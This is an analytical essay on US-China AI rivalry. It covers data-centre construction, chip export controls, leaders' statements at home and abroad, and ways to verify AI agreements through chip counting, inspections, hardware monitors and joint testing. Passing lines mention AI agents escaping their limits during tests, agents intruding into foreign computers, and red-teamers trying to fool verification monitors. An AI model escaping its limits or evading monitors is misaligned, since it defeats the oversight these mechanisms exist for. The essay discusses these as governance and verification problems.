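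In November 2025 Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a government programme that he said required an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. The largest machine the department had announced by the time of the order, Solstice, would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and draw roughly a fifth as much power as Colossus 2. A government that wanted its own frontier developer would need far more than that, and Washington has so far left frontier development to companies. Beijing could still take the comparison with the atomic bomb at face value.

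### What China is building

Beijing directs more of its buildout through state plans and funds, although companies such as Alibaba also invest heavily.

| Programme | Date | Size or target |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Data, Western Computing, the core of the national computing network | 2022 | Eight regional data-centre hubs, several in the west, where land and power are cheap |
| Third national chip fund | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan, about 47 billion dollars |
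| National AI industry fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan, about 8 billion dollars |
| AI Plus | August 2025 | More than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030 |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | March 2026 | Core digital industries to reach 12.5% of the economy by 2030; very large computing clusters |

AI Plus is the State Council's plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Its main targets are for how widely people use AI, and officials could meet them with today's models. Meeting them would take a lot of compute for inference, so China would have to keep building data centres even if it stopped training larger models.

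In the third quarter, the four American companies spent the equivalent of the entire national AI fund in less than four days. Alibaba has pledged 380 billion yuan over three years from 2025, which is several times the size of the fund but only about a quarter of what Amazon plans to spend in 2026 alone. Chinese construction costs are lower, and some state support comes as cheap land and electricity, so comparing the sums in dollars exaggerates the gap.

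Some of China's data-centre construction also has little to do with AI strategy. Local governments rushed to build after ChatGPT appeared, and Chinese media reported in 2025 that many of the new centres stood largely idle. Officials wanted growth and subsidies, and would have wanted them whatever Beijing planned for frontier AI.

China's position depends on how quickly its chipmakers improve. In September 2025 Huawei published a schedule of new AI chips for each year to 2028. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market by August, partly because Beijing kept most foreign ones out. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, Nvidia's H200 is not its newest chip but is useful for training and has capabilities that the Chinese alternatives lack.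 According to The Straits Times, Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind". He had an interest, however, in showing that American controls work.

### Why a restrainer might build too

A data centre that can train a model can also run it for customers, and outsiders can't tell which it is doing. Customers are paying for some of the American capacity. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year to 30.7 billion dollars and that demand for its data centres exceeded what it could supply. A government that had agreed to stop training larger models would have no reason to stop companies from selling access to existing ones.

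The construction also reveals less about Washington because it depends on investors' money. Google, Meta and Amazon spent more cash than they took in during the quarter, and the four companies lost about 900 billion dollars of market value in one day after they reported it. Alphabet, Google's parent, now plans to raise 85 billion dollars by selling shares, and Meta 95 billion. If investors refused and building slowed, Beijing might mistake a shortage of money for restraint.

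The third reason is that a large data centre takes years to plan and build, so a government that hoped for a deal on training might still want the capacity in case its rival refused or cheated.

But computing capacity that one country builds as insurance also threatens its rival. With a gigawatt of chips already installed, a country could break a promise to pause training and finish a very large run before its rival had connected a new site to the grid. Even if Colossus 2 held only chips as old as the H100, each drawing about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, it could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's order, in about two days. Construction is therefore weak evidence of whether a country would agree to slow down, and better evidence of how quickly it could break such an agreement.

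Suppose 80% of restrainers and 95% of racers in the American government's position would let companies build on this scale. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.84, so Chinese analysts who thought there was a 20% chance the United States was a restrainer should lower their estimate to about 17%. Further sites would lower it by even less, because they are part of the same boom. If Washington had instead stopped the construction, which 20% of restrainers and 5% of racers would do, the estimate should rise from 20% to 50%.

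### Patterns that would tell a rival more

The share of compute used for training would be more informative than total compute, as long as analysts also look at the amount used for training. A country that doubled its compute and cut the training share from 50% to 30% would still be using a fifth more compute for training than before. Companies rarely publish such figures. CNA relays a July report that Beijing wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese processors for inference. If that is right, H200 imports may be a better indirect indicator of Chinese training plans than the number of new data centres.

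Secret sites would also be stronger evidence of frontier training than commercial ones. A company that sells computing power has to find customers, connect to the grid and satisfy investors, all of which leave public traces. A government that paid for a large cluster through hidden budgets would forgo revenue from customers, and would probably do so only if the work mattered a great deal to it. Secrecy would not prove that the work was frontier training, though, because intelligence agencies also keep ordinary data centres secret.

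Military ownership of a data centre would be strong evidence that a state wanted the capacity for itself, especially if the army ran the cluster and trained general-purpose models on it, but analysts would have to distinguish ownership from looser ties. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four federal sites for private data centres, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, both of which helped to make American nuclear weapons. A Chinese analyst looking at a map might mistake the leasing of land that already had power lines for a weapons programme. Americans face the same problem with Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as having ties to the Chinese military but which mainly serve civilians.

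A cluster that no customer could pay for would also need explaining. One possible reason is that racers would build it to train models they did not mean to sell. But officials also build things nobody needs, as China's idle local data centres show.

### Chip controls and the size of the lead

Export controls are better evidence of what Washington wants from Beijing than data centre construction is, because American officials aim the controls at China. A government seeking a lead wants its rival as far behind as possible, while one seeking a balance would be satisfied if neither side could dominate the other.

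American officials have often described the first aim. In September 2022, shortly before the first controls, Jake Sullivan said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, justified them more narrowly, as a way to deny China chips "critical for military advantage". But the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Biden administration's last week, called it essential that the world's AI "runs on American rails". The Trump administration's phrase, quoted in MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026), is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

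What Washington has done is less consistent.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 and October 2023 | Commerce restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The US bans sales of the H20 | Tighter |
| July 2025 | The US promises licences for the H20 again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales to approved Chinese buyers | Looser |
| January 2026 | Commerce writes the H200 terms into a rule | Looser |
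| May 2026 | Commerce states that Chinese-owned firms abroad also need licences | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips | Tighter |

The change in export policy for Nvidia's H200 chip is the best evidence that Washington might accept less than maximum advantage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for H200 sales to China with case-by-case review. The conditions still protected the American lead. Sales to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers, and an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The government also collected a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United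 States on their way to China.

On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Congressman Brian Mast published figures on AI chip licences. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of them, H200s and similar chips from AMD, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on the Pentagon's list. If sellers had delivered every approved chip, the chips would have drawn about 1.2 gigawatts, more than the Colossus 2 data centre.

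A government trying to keep the largest possible lead would be unlikely to approve that many. But the approvals do not look like an attempt at balance either, because Nvidia had lobbied for them, they followed trade talks, and nobody asked China to limit its models in return. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". By that reasoning, Chinese developers' dependence on American chips is part of the American lead.

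American officials also disagreed with each other. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In July he told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Bessent complained publicly that Commerce had been slow to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Washington later tightened the rules.

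### The November 2026 rule

The new rule closes a loophole that let Chinese companies rent time in other countries on Nvidia's best chips, which they could not buy. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

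Commerce had already moved towards closing it. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) describe guidance from 31 May under which a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips even if it is based outside China. Since 19 November, sellers have also needed a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the control can apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to such a company. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence. Commerce also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies that report monthly.

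The limit is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Even at its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster of that size would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If American officials were worried only about China training a frontier model, they could have set the limit many times higher. They may have feared that companies would split a training run among many small rentals, though the rule also counts linked data centres together. The limit will apply to ordinary commercial use of AI, except for systems that recommend products or videos.

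The Cairo Review essay, written more than a year earlier, argued that controls on overseas computing could not be about the Chinese military, because no government would let its armed forces process sensitive data in another country. That seems right about military operations, but it overlooks that a company could train a model abroad on public data and bring the finished weights home for any user, including the army.

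Commerce said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites an expert who said he had never seen this before. Washington issued the rule three days before Trump met Xi, though it could have waited a week to show goodwill. However, officials were also under pressure from the Nvidia scandal. The rule also formally cancelled Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, but this loosened nothing in practice because Commerce had never enforced it. Bessent said afterwards that no further limits on older chips were needed. Commerce had eased controls for the United Arab Emirates in July, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. Washington seems happy for other countries to build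 large data centres if they use American chips and keep Chinese companies out.

A Chinese analyst therefore has good reason to think that Washington wants a lead, but this does not show that Washington would refuse restraint. Some supporters of the controls think that a country far ahead can safely slow down, and that its rivals will accept limits only when they have no hope of catching up. The Cairo Review criticises this view, warning that Beijing might use force over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, before accepting such limits. China's Ministry of Commerce has so far promised unspecified countermeasures to the November rule.

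### Held back or holding back

Chip controls also make Chinese restraint harder for Washington to recognise. The tighter the controls, the more likely it is that a Chinese company trained a small model because it lacked chips, and the less credit Washington would give a real decision to hold back.

Chinese companies also have more compute than official channels supply. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. If he is right, some of these companies were less constrained than American officials assumed.

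The H200 is a rare case in which China could have had more compute and turned it down. According to CNA, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in November because Beijing would not approve large imports. Together they would draw about 840 megawatts, nearly as much as Colossus 2. Chinese companies wanted the chips. An eight-chip server cost more than six million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier, and several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000 chips.

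A government that expected the race to end within a year or two would probably have let the chips in. Beijing's refusal is therefore some evidence that it is not racing on that timeline. It is much weaker evidence of restraint, because Beijing is known to want less dependence on American suppliers. A government planning for a longer race would accept slower training now to have its own chip industry later, especially when Washington changes its rules so often. Nvidia showed the risk of that dependence on 17 November, when it announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

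### Whether the two countries are in the same race

Some observers explain choices like this by arguing that China is pursuing a goal other than AGI. Kulacki bases his version of this argument on a talk in Tokyo by the Chinese university expert who said that AGI is not driving Party policy. In his account, hundreds of small and medium-sized Chinese companies compete to sell AI that is useful now, and China puts more effort into robots and factory automation, where the United States lags. He says that most American AI spending comes from a few large companies pursuing a superintelligence that may never arrive. AI Plus fits this description well, since its targets are for how much AI is used.

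If Kulacki is right, American fear of losing a race to AGI rests partly on a mistake, and so does the case for controls that push China towards self-sufficiency. Chinese restraint would also be less impressive, since Beijing would lose little by promising not to build models it did not want.

The weakest point in his argument, which he concedes, is that China's biggest AI companies are also pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Frontier models come from companies of this size, so what hundreds of smaller firms do matters little to an American official worried about a decisive lead. MacCarthy describes the two countries as fighting a single battle for supremacy, though he wants their governments to cooperate. Researchers at CSET made a different objection in a 2025 study of Wuhan, where they found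 officials and scientists treating AI in robots and city systems as another route to AGI. On that view, China's interest in using AI in factories could be part of the same race.

Kulacki also relies on one unnamed expert speaking to foreigners, and the spending gap is inconclusive, because a country that cannot buy the best chips will spend less on them whatever its aims. Beijing's handling of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be better evidence. If it admitted them all and gave most of them to two or three companies for training, the claim that China is running a different race would be much harder to defend.

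## What each government says at home and abroad

Kulacki's evidence that AGI does not drive Chinese policy came from an expert speaking to foreigners in Tokyo. An American analyst might want to know whether Chinese officials tell Chinese readers the same thing. To check either government, the analyst can compare two statements on the same subject from the same few weeks, one for foreigners and one for the government's own officials or voters. If a government offers restraint abroad but promises victory at home, the offer looks like a trick.

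That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The same speaker deals with the same question in both statements.
2. Each audience hears only its own statement.
3. The speaker has less reason to pretend at home than abroad.

### Bessent's two November appearances

On 10 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent gave a prepared speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which promotes contacts between the two countries. He said he expected the new dialogue to let both sides share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. Ten days later he told the business channel CNBC that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said were already being used in cyberattacks.

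Bessent spoke of both cooperation and rivalry in New York and on CNBC. In New York he warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries, and on CNBC he announced the military understanding from Shenzhen. A suspicious Chinese reader could still say that he emphasized cooperation to diplomats and rivalry to investors, but his audiences overlapped, since the New York speech was to Americans and any Chinese diplomat can watch CNBC. A speaker who knows that both sides will hear everything has little to gain from telling two stories, so the second premise fails here.

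Bessent made similar remarks earlier. In May he told CNBC that keeping the US lead was "of utmost importance" and attributed Beijing's interest in guardrails to that lead, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States could hold such talks "because we are in the lead". In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. In September, after meeting his Chinese counterpart, he said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals, and common threats".

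Bessent has told every audience that the US lead in AI comes first and makes the talks possible, so he probably believes it. This is less welcome to Beijing than a contradiction between his statements would be. He has not said what would happen to the talks if China drew level, so his offer to talk resembles the company pledges that lapse when a rival catches up.

### Trump's "joint guardrails"

President Trump's remarks are harder to fit together.

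| Date in 2026 | Setting | What Trump said |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | Reporters on the flight home from Beijing | He and Xi discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" |
| 13 September | American reporters | "Whoever wins AI wins", though authorities "can put guardrails" |
| 24 September | Social media, before meeting Xi in Washington | "I want to leave it exactly where it is" |
| 26 September | Reporters at the White House | The US is "not going to be putting on brakes" |
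| 19 November | Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen | The US opposes "anything to control or stifle SI" |
| 20 November | Reporters at the White House | He and Xi will do "some joint guardrails" |

In his two November statements, made a day apart, Trump sounded tougher abroad than at home, the opposite of what the test is designed to catch. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The next day, in Washington, he said super intelligence "may be too super" and announced the guardrails.

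He may have meant that he rejects rules from international bodies but would accept a deal with Xi alone. In Shenzhen he also said that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. The word "anything" counts against this reading, because a bilateral limit on training would also control the technology. His guardrails could equally be only the incident channel and the military understanding, neither of which slows AI development. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Without those details, nobody can tell whether he was addressing the same question on both days, as the first premise requires.

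Trump also had domestic reasons to sound careful. His party had just lost the midterm elections, voters in both parties had objected to unlimited data-centre building, and growing technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director. In the same briefing, he urged communities not to shut data centres out and threatened companies that built them abroad. A Chinese analyst could reasonably see his talk of guardrails as an attempt to reassure worried voters.

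The September remarks went the other way. Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reports that Trump's post about leaving AI where it was continued, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Later that day at the White House, Xi called for AI to stay "always under human control". NDTV Profit's *Trump Says US, China Want To Leave AI Exactly Where It Is* adds that Trump thought the department could watch the industry and step in if necessary, in place of broad new rules. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that two days later, after Xi's visit had ended, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

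He spoke of guardrails after both of his meetings with Xi in China and turned against them around the meeting in Washington. The May remark led to talks and an agreement on an incident channel, but not to limits on any model. That record is a better guide to the November promise than the promise's wording.

### American speeches against global rules

American officials have said the same thing to every audience about AI rules from international bodies. After Vance's speech in Paris, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump made a similar argument to the General Assembly in September 2026 and to the APEC leaders in November. At home, the 2025 AI Action Plan set out the same position for officials, and the American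 vote against the UN's scientific panel was consistent with it.

Trump delivered the November version in Xi's country, to leaders who had heard Xi promote a global AI body at their previous summit. Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* shows that he had rejected any slowdown in similar terms to American reporters two months earlier. A speaker has less reason to pretend when he tells his hosts what they don't want to hear than when he flatters them. This is good evidence that his administration will not accept limits from an international organisation.

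Washington objects to agreements that might hold American companies back, not to international agreements as such. Four days before the APEC speech, the United States and nine partners, including India and Japan, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. A bilateral deal with China could also hold American companies back.

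### China's global proposals and its plans at home

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. In the short text, China asks developers to keep AI under human control and says every country has an equal right to develop and use it. China also opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for American sanctions.

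China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at an AI conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan. Its 13 points include risk assessment, sharing information about threats, and helping poorer countries with computing infrastructure. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded a year later. Xi first promoted it himself at the APEC summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. He said it could set governance rules and help make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025).

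Four days before that speech, the Party published its recommendations for the new Five-Year Plan. It told Chinese officials to take "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies, and to gain the lead in industrial uses of AI. In a shorter passage, it told them to improve AI laws and ethical rules.

The text for foreigners presents AI as a public good, while the text for Chinese readers presents it as a contest. This doesn't mean Xi broke a promise, because he had offered foreigners cooperation but not restraint. Neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan asks any country to train smaller models. Beijing can pursue chip breakthroughs while giving foreigners cheap models, and it would want to do both if it were racing. Xi also used the phrase "public good" at home, to the Politburo in April 2025, which suggests that he does want Chinese AI to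 spread widely.

Xi's statements on military AI at home and abroad differ in a similar way. His report to the 2022 Party Congress called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces, while abroad he has accepted human control over nuclear weapons and, if Bessent is right, over major operations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. The army could pursue that aim while keeping a person in charge of each major operation, as the Pentagon can with its planned Autonomous Warfare Command.

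Two Chinese statements from September 2026 point the other way. In front of foreign journalists, the Foreign Ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering", while the minister of state security was calling in print for faster work on AI's risks. If Beijing used safety only as a diplomatic theme, it would be expected to sound more worried abroad than at home. The statements conflict less than they seem to, since the Foreign Ministry was defending China rather than denying the risks, and the security minister may have wanted a larger role for his own ministry.

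The most direct way to check China's public appeals would be to compare them with what its delegates say in private. Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI talks with China under Biden, said after the Beijing summit that the Chinese delegates at the 2024 talks "weren't really interested in negotiating in good faith on shared risks". Tech Times reports that he thinks their first priority was catching up. If he is right, Beijing publicly offers to cooperate on safety but discusses export controls in private. But McGuire worked for the American side, and neither government has published a transcript.

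### Chinese and English versions

Chinese propaganda officials have long followed the rule *neiwai youbie*, "insiders and outsiders are different". When the Chinese and English versions of the same text differ, the difference is unlikely to come from a change in speaker, subject or date.

The Chinese and English texts of the 2023 Initiative match on human control. But the Chinese text accuses unnamed countries of "maliciously" (*eyi*) obstructing others' AI development and cutting supply chains, while the official English text describes the same conduct without the adverb. The Chinese version is therefore harsher about the United States but no different on risk. The translators may have left out the adverb to avoid offence, which is ordinary in diplomacy and is not evidence of whether China would slow down.

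Translation can also make statements at home and abroad seem to conflict when they don't. In April 2023 the Politburo asked officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean artificial general intelligence, and read that way it seems to contradict Kulacki's expert in Tokyo. It can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot, a natural concern five months after the release of ChatGPT. In any case, the expert was an academic, so he was not giving his government's official view.

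In its readout of a meeting, each government chooses which of the other's words to publish. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" on the same day that he spoke against controls at APEC. This could reflect a softer private position, but Beijing also had an interest in making him sound cooperative.

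### Whether leaders are more honest at home

The third premise is the weakest, because leaders also have audiences to please at home. Elected officials win votes by sounding tough on a rival, and agencies win budgets by describing the rival as close behind. Congressman Mast called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain" two days after Bessent's June remark. China's leaders face no competitive elections, but they can gain from tough talk too. In survey experiments, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) found that Chinese citizens approved of their government's vague and ultimately empty threats in territorial disputes.

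What a government says at home and abroad can also differ because its officials disagree. Commerce Secretary Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China and Bessent has been more hawkish, according to KJZZ, yet Bessent has been among the more cautious members of the team on AI safety. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump told Xi they would "never have a problem" while they were both in charge. Bessent and Secretary of State Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the new chip restrictions, were beside him. Officials in Beijing seem to have blamed the restrictions on divisions in the administration and courted Trump all the more. The record also allows a less favourable reading of Trump, since he could have stopped the restrictions.

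Finally, a leader may talk tough at home to hide a concession. On 27 October 1962, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey if Moscow kept the promise secret. In public, the administration denied any trade. The missiles were gone by the following April. An analyst who relied only on what Washington said at home would have missed the part of the settlement that mattered most to Moscow.

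Something similar may have happened on a much smaller scale in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments had just held AI talks while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. The next day, the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Trump's public refusals may have helped him accept both without his supporters complaining that he had given in.

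A statement is good evidence of a government's intentions when its audience would rather have heard the opposite. An American president who told a rally that he would let China catch up in AI would be taking a political risk, but telling Beijing the same thing in private might carry no such risk unless it leaked. A promise made at home that voters already want to hear is no better evidence than one made abroad.

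### What each combination supports

The table uses invented probabilities that restrainers and racers would produce each combination. As before, the analyst starts with a 20% estimate that the other side is a restrainer.

| Abroad | At home | Restrainers | Racers | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 30% | 10% | 43% |
| Restraint | Rivalry | 35% | 45% | 16% |
| Rivalry | Restraint | 10% | 5% | 33% |
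| Rivalry | Rivalry | 25% | 40% | 14% |

The second row, the supposed sign of deceit, lowers the estimate only from 20% to 16%, because many sincere restrainers would also talk tough to their voters. If only 5% of them did so, the estimate would fall to about 3%. The strength of the test therefore depends on how often honest leaders exaggerate rivalry at home, and the evidence above suggests that they do it a lot. Matching messages of restraint at home and abroad would be the most informative result, but neither government has publicly promised any audience that it would limit training, so no pair belongs in the top row.

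Taken at face value, Trump's November remarks fall in the third row and his September remarks in the fourth. Counting both as independent evidence would raise a Chinese analyst's estimate only from 20% to 24%. Bessent's remarks are closest to the fourth row because he puts the lead first for every audience. He also offers to manage risks, but a racer might make the same offer.

There appears to be no systematic published study of gaps between what governments say about AI at home and abroad. The nearest work is on the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min (2019) statistically analyzed more than 18,000 declassified documents to see what changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Actions mattered most, followed by private statements and then public ones. Promises of restraint may work differently from the threats they studied, but their result suggests that what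 Bessent's counterparts say inside the dialogue will influence Washington more than Xi's speeches.

A study of AI statements would have to set its rule for choosing pairs of statements before reading them. Three of Trump's six remarks allow for guardrails and three do not, so an analyst who picks quotations after reading them can conclude that he is hiding his ambitions, hiding a concession, or undecided.

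## Commitments the other side can check

If Chinese officials could count the chips in American data centres and see what they were being used for, they would depend much less on what Trump says about guardrails. A government that is still training larger models can announce that it has stopped as easily as one that has, but it would not want foreign inspectors in the building where the training takes place.

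*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two tasks: a country has to show that it uses its declared compute as it claims, and that it has no large stock of undeclared compute. The first is not enough on its own, because a government could open every known data centre to inspectors and still train its best model in a secret one.

Six moves would let a rival check something for itself. Washington and Beijing have publicly agreed on only one, the incident channel.

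| Move | What the rival learns | Cost mechanism | How a racer could cheat | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare large data centres and training runs | Where the compute is and how large the runs are | Tied hands | Leave out a site or split a run | Yes |
| Notify incidents | Which safeguards failed | Sunk cost; tied hands if silence breaks a rule | Stay silent | Yes, once the two sides agree on thresholds |
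| Test models jointly | What a model can do | Sunk cost | Submit a weaker model | Partly |
| Monitor chips | Whether chips are training models or serving users | Installment cost | Tamper with the monitor or disguise the work | Prototypes only |
| Inspect sites | How many chips there are and whether they leave | Installment cost | Hide another site | Yes |
| Place compute in a third country | How much the sender is ready to lose | Reducible cost | Build replacements, then break the promise | The buildings, but not a host both sides trust |

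### Counting chips and watching what they do

Declarations are the easiest commitment to make. Each government would tell the other where its large data centres are, how many AI chips they hold, and when a company plans a training run above an agreed size, such as the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's executive order. A false declaration has no consequences until somebody discovers it, so declarations constrain a government only if the other side can check them.

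Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, so new ones are fairly easy to count. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a secret project might never need a conspicuous data centre. American sales records would not include smuggled chips or those that Huawei makes, so Beijing would have to declare how many chips its own factories produce.

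Inspectors could start work at once by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to show whether any are removed. The INF Treaty offers a precedent. For 13 years American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what came out of its gates, while inspectors from Moscow did the same at a plant in Utah. Data centres are harder to inspect this way, because a country can break an agreement using chips that never leave the building.

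Inspectors would therefore also need to account for how the chips' time was used. The operator would log every job, and the inspectors would re-run a sample to check the results. They would then work out whether the unexplained time was long enough for a forbidden run. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips as fast as the H100, and inspectors can account for 95% of their time. At theoretical maximum speed, the other 5% could perform 10²⁶ operations in about eight months. If inspectors could account for 99%, the remaining 1% would need more than three years, but a country with ten such sites could pool the unexplained time and finish in four months.

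Hardware could make the log harder to fake. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips that record the chips' activity, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure power use. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a signal from a known server. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, since no signal travels faster than light. To fake a chip's location, someone would have to extract the secret key it uses to sign its answers.

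The simplest method may be to slow the cables between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users send out little. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and slow links to everything else. These chips could serve users efficiently but could not usefully join a large training run, and inspectors would not need to see the code.

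Most of this equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could bypass the hardware methods until engineers make substantial progress. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written in the second half of 2026 by a firm that builds such devices, describes a pilot on a single rack of H200s. A second company, Lucid Computing, runs racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to fool the monitors on them and publishes its results even when the monitors fail.

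Beijing might also refuse the equipment, because a feature that lets Washington check Chinese compliance could look like an American spying device. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained ways to track their location or shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that they did.

### Joint tests and early warnings

The American testing centre can already download and test open Chinese models, while Chinese testers cannot do the same with closed American ones. If each side let the other's testers run a few agreed tests on its best model, Washington would therefore give up more than Beijing. A government racing to lead in AI might welcome a test that showed its lead, but it would be less keen on one that showed how easily its AI agents escaped their limits.

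A racer could also submit a weaker model for testing than the one it used. Scher and Thiergart would prevent this by running the test in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, and by checking that the weights match those in use. Even if no one cheats, the test may show little, because researchers are still learning how to measure dangerous abilities.

Incident reports need no new technology. The two governments could agree, for example, to tell each other within three days whenever an AI agent entered a foreign computer without permission. Failing to report an intrusion would then break the agreement, and a government that hid one would risk exposure because the victim might discover it. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest a similar commitment to make contact between scheduled meetings when something urgent happens. But a government racing to develop AI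 could report every accident and keep training, so even a perfect reporting record would be stronger evidence of honesty than of restraint.

### What inspection gives away

An inspector who checks that a company is not training a forbidden model may learn how it trains the permitted ones. In a war, a list of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also threaten a state's security.

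This can deter an honest sender. In the earlier invented example, a restrainer gained 5 points by convincing China. If open inspection exposed secrets worth 6 points, the restrainer would refuse, and Beijing might wrongly conclude that it had something to hide. Tools that cut the loss to 2 points would let it accept. They would help a racer much less, because its main loss would be the secret training run it had to abandon.

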